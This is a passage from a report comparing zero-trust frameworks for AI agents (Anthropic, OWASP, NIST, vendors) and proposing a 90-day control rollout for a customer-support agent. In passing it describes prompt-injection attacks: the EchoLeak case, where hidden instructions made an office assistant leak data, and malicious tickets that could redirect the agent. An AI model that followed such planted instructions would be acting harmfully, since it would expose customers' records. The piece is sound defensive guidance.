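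Anthropic's tiers appear under two sets of names. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* lists Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, as do the identity industry group IDSA and the compliance company Sprinto, which suggests that Anthropic's guide itself uses these names. A supplier that claims to meet "Advanced" could therefore mean the middle tier or the top one, so the company should ask it to name the controls and the edition of the guide. According to Pomerium, most organisations should aim for the middle tier.

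*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical essay on the guide, objects that the guide names no authors and cites no sources. The essay also finds historical errors. The guide traces zero trust from a 1994 doctoral thesis straight to NIST's 2020 publication, omitting the Jericho Forum, Kindervag and Google, and gives all US federal agencies a single 2027 deadline that never existed. The critic still considers the security advice competent. A control can be useful without references, but readers can't see why it belongs in one tier and not another.

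The critic's favourite part of the guide is its advice to ask whether each control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. An AI attacker can keep trying long after a person would have given up, so a control that only adds effort may eventually fail. The question is useful for an approval prompt, which an attacker can trigger repeatedly, but too strict for a rate limit, which can greatly reduce the loss from theft without making theft impossible. The critic also notes that AI attackers have to pay for the computing they use.

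OWASP's list has better evidence that the risks exist. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues gives an example for six of the ten risks, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made an AI office assistant leak data. The list's reviewers included people from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon and the Alan Turing Institute. An incident shows that something can go wrong, but it doesn't show that the suggested remedy would have prevented it or that a company should buy that remedy first.

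NIST's overlays may eventually be the easiest to audit because they will specify individual controls. So far the project has published only a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, so suppliers can't yet comply with a NIST overlay for agents. In October the project replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name.

### Segmentation, identity or monitoring first

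The frameworks do not specify what a company with a limited budget should buy first. Jaushin Lee, interviewed in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, would segment the developer environment before monitoring AI tools. He argues that segmentation can contain new kinds of attack, and that nobody can write permissions fast enough for large groups of short-lived agents. He concedes that segmentation takes time to plan and that an urgent audit could make monitoring the first priority. Lee is the chief executive of Zentera Systems, which sells segmentation, and he gives no figures for his claim that it reduces more risk per dollar.

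Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) calls identity the best way to stop attackers from redirecting agents or misusing their tools. Auth0 sells identity services, while ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certificates, has less at stake in any one product. ISACA recommends creating a live inventory of agents, data connections and machine identities, then limiting their access. This is good advice for a company that doesn't know how many agents it has.

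Palo Alto Networks recommends watching for unusual tool use and keeping full records of tool calls. It sells products for this kind of monitoring, but it also recommends least privilege and approval of high-impact actions. Clinton makes a more practical case for giving an agent to a small group, watching what it does, and then expanding. His employer sells agents, which companies can adopt sooner if they follow this advice. *Zero Trust for AI Agents* (Valenzuela, 2026), a checklist from the training organisation SANS, puts monitoring after an inventory, least privilege and the wider architecture. The checklist supports a course that Valenzuela wrote, and he is also a vice president at Arctic Wolf, which sells security monitoring.

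These positions differ partly because they concern different systems. Lee is mainly concerned with developers, whose machines run new packages every day and need many connections. Segmentation is a strong first choice for those machines. The support agent has few connections, and its most exposed entry point is a ticket form that anyone can use. The one-customer limit in the tool server protects against a malicious ticket more than segmentation, identity checks or monitoring do.

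The support company should therefore pay for narrow permissions first, along with only the identity checks and logging needed to make them work. A separate account for the agent is enough at the start, and a full system of short-lived certificates can wait a few weeks.

### A 90-day order for the support agent

Suppose the company is piloting the agent on 50 of its 500 daily tickets. The agent shares a service account with other programs, and that account can read all 200,000 customer records. These details and the dates below are illustrative.

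| Days | Step | Reason for doing it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | Give the agent its own account, cap it at 100 records a day, list its connections, keys and suppliers, and test the off switch | With a shared account, the company can't stop the agent without stopping other programs |
| 8–21 | Limit each ticket to the sender's record and the reply to the address on file; require staff approval for refunds and account mergers | Anyone can send a malicious ticket, and the agent can still read strangers' records |
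| 22–35 | Block unlisted connections and move stored keys out of the agent's container | This limits a malicious package even before anyone has discovered it |
| 36–50 | Complete the dependency map, pin versions and open the internal registry | The work is slow, and the connection limits give some protection in the meantime |
| 51–65 | Introduce short-lived certificates and tokens, and agree with vendors how to withdraw access | It depends on outside firms, so the company should contact them in the first week |
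| 66–78 | Turn on alerts and automatic responses | The company now has written limits and two months of logs to compare with |
| 79–90 | Run every test in the first table, the script that obeys attackers, and the day without the model | The agent is about to take all the tickets |

The first-week cap is a stopgap that an engineer can add in an afternoon. It allows twice as many records as the pilot needs and limits a thief to about 2,100 records by day 21 instead of the whole database.

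Logging starts on day 1 because the company will need the early logs if it later discovers that an attack began during the pilot. Alerts come much later, once each ticket has limits to check against.

The company should raise the number of tickets the agent handles as the controls pass their tests, not on fixed dates. It could keep the pilot at 50 tickets a day until the one-customer limit and the connection limits pass, then raise it to 200, and to 500 only after the final round of tests. If engineers fall behind, they can postpone the certificates and keep the agent at 200 tickets a day. They shouldn't postpone the one-customer limit, because every extra ticket gives an attacker another attempt.

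Other companies would need a different order. A company with dozens of uncounted agents should spend its first weeks on the inventory, as ISACA and Valenzuela advise. A company whose agents write and run code should move the connection limits to the first week. If the support company's agent fails the final withdrawal test because the helpdesk vendor takes an hour to cut off access, the company can block the agent from using that vendor's write functions until the vendor fixes the delay.
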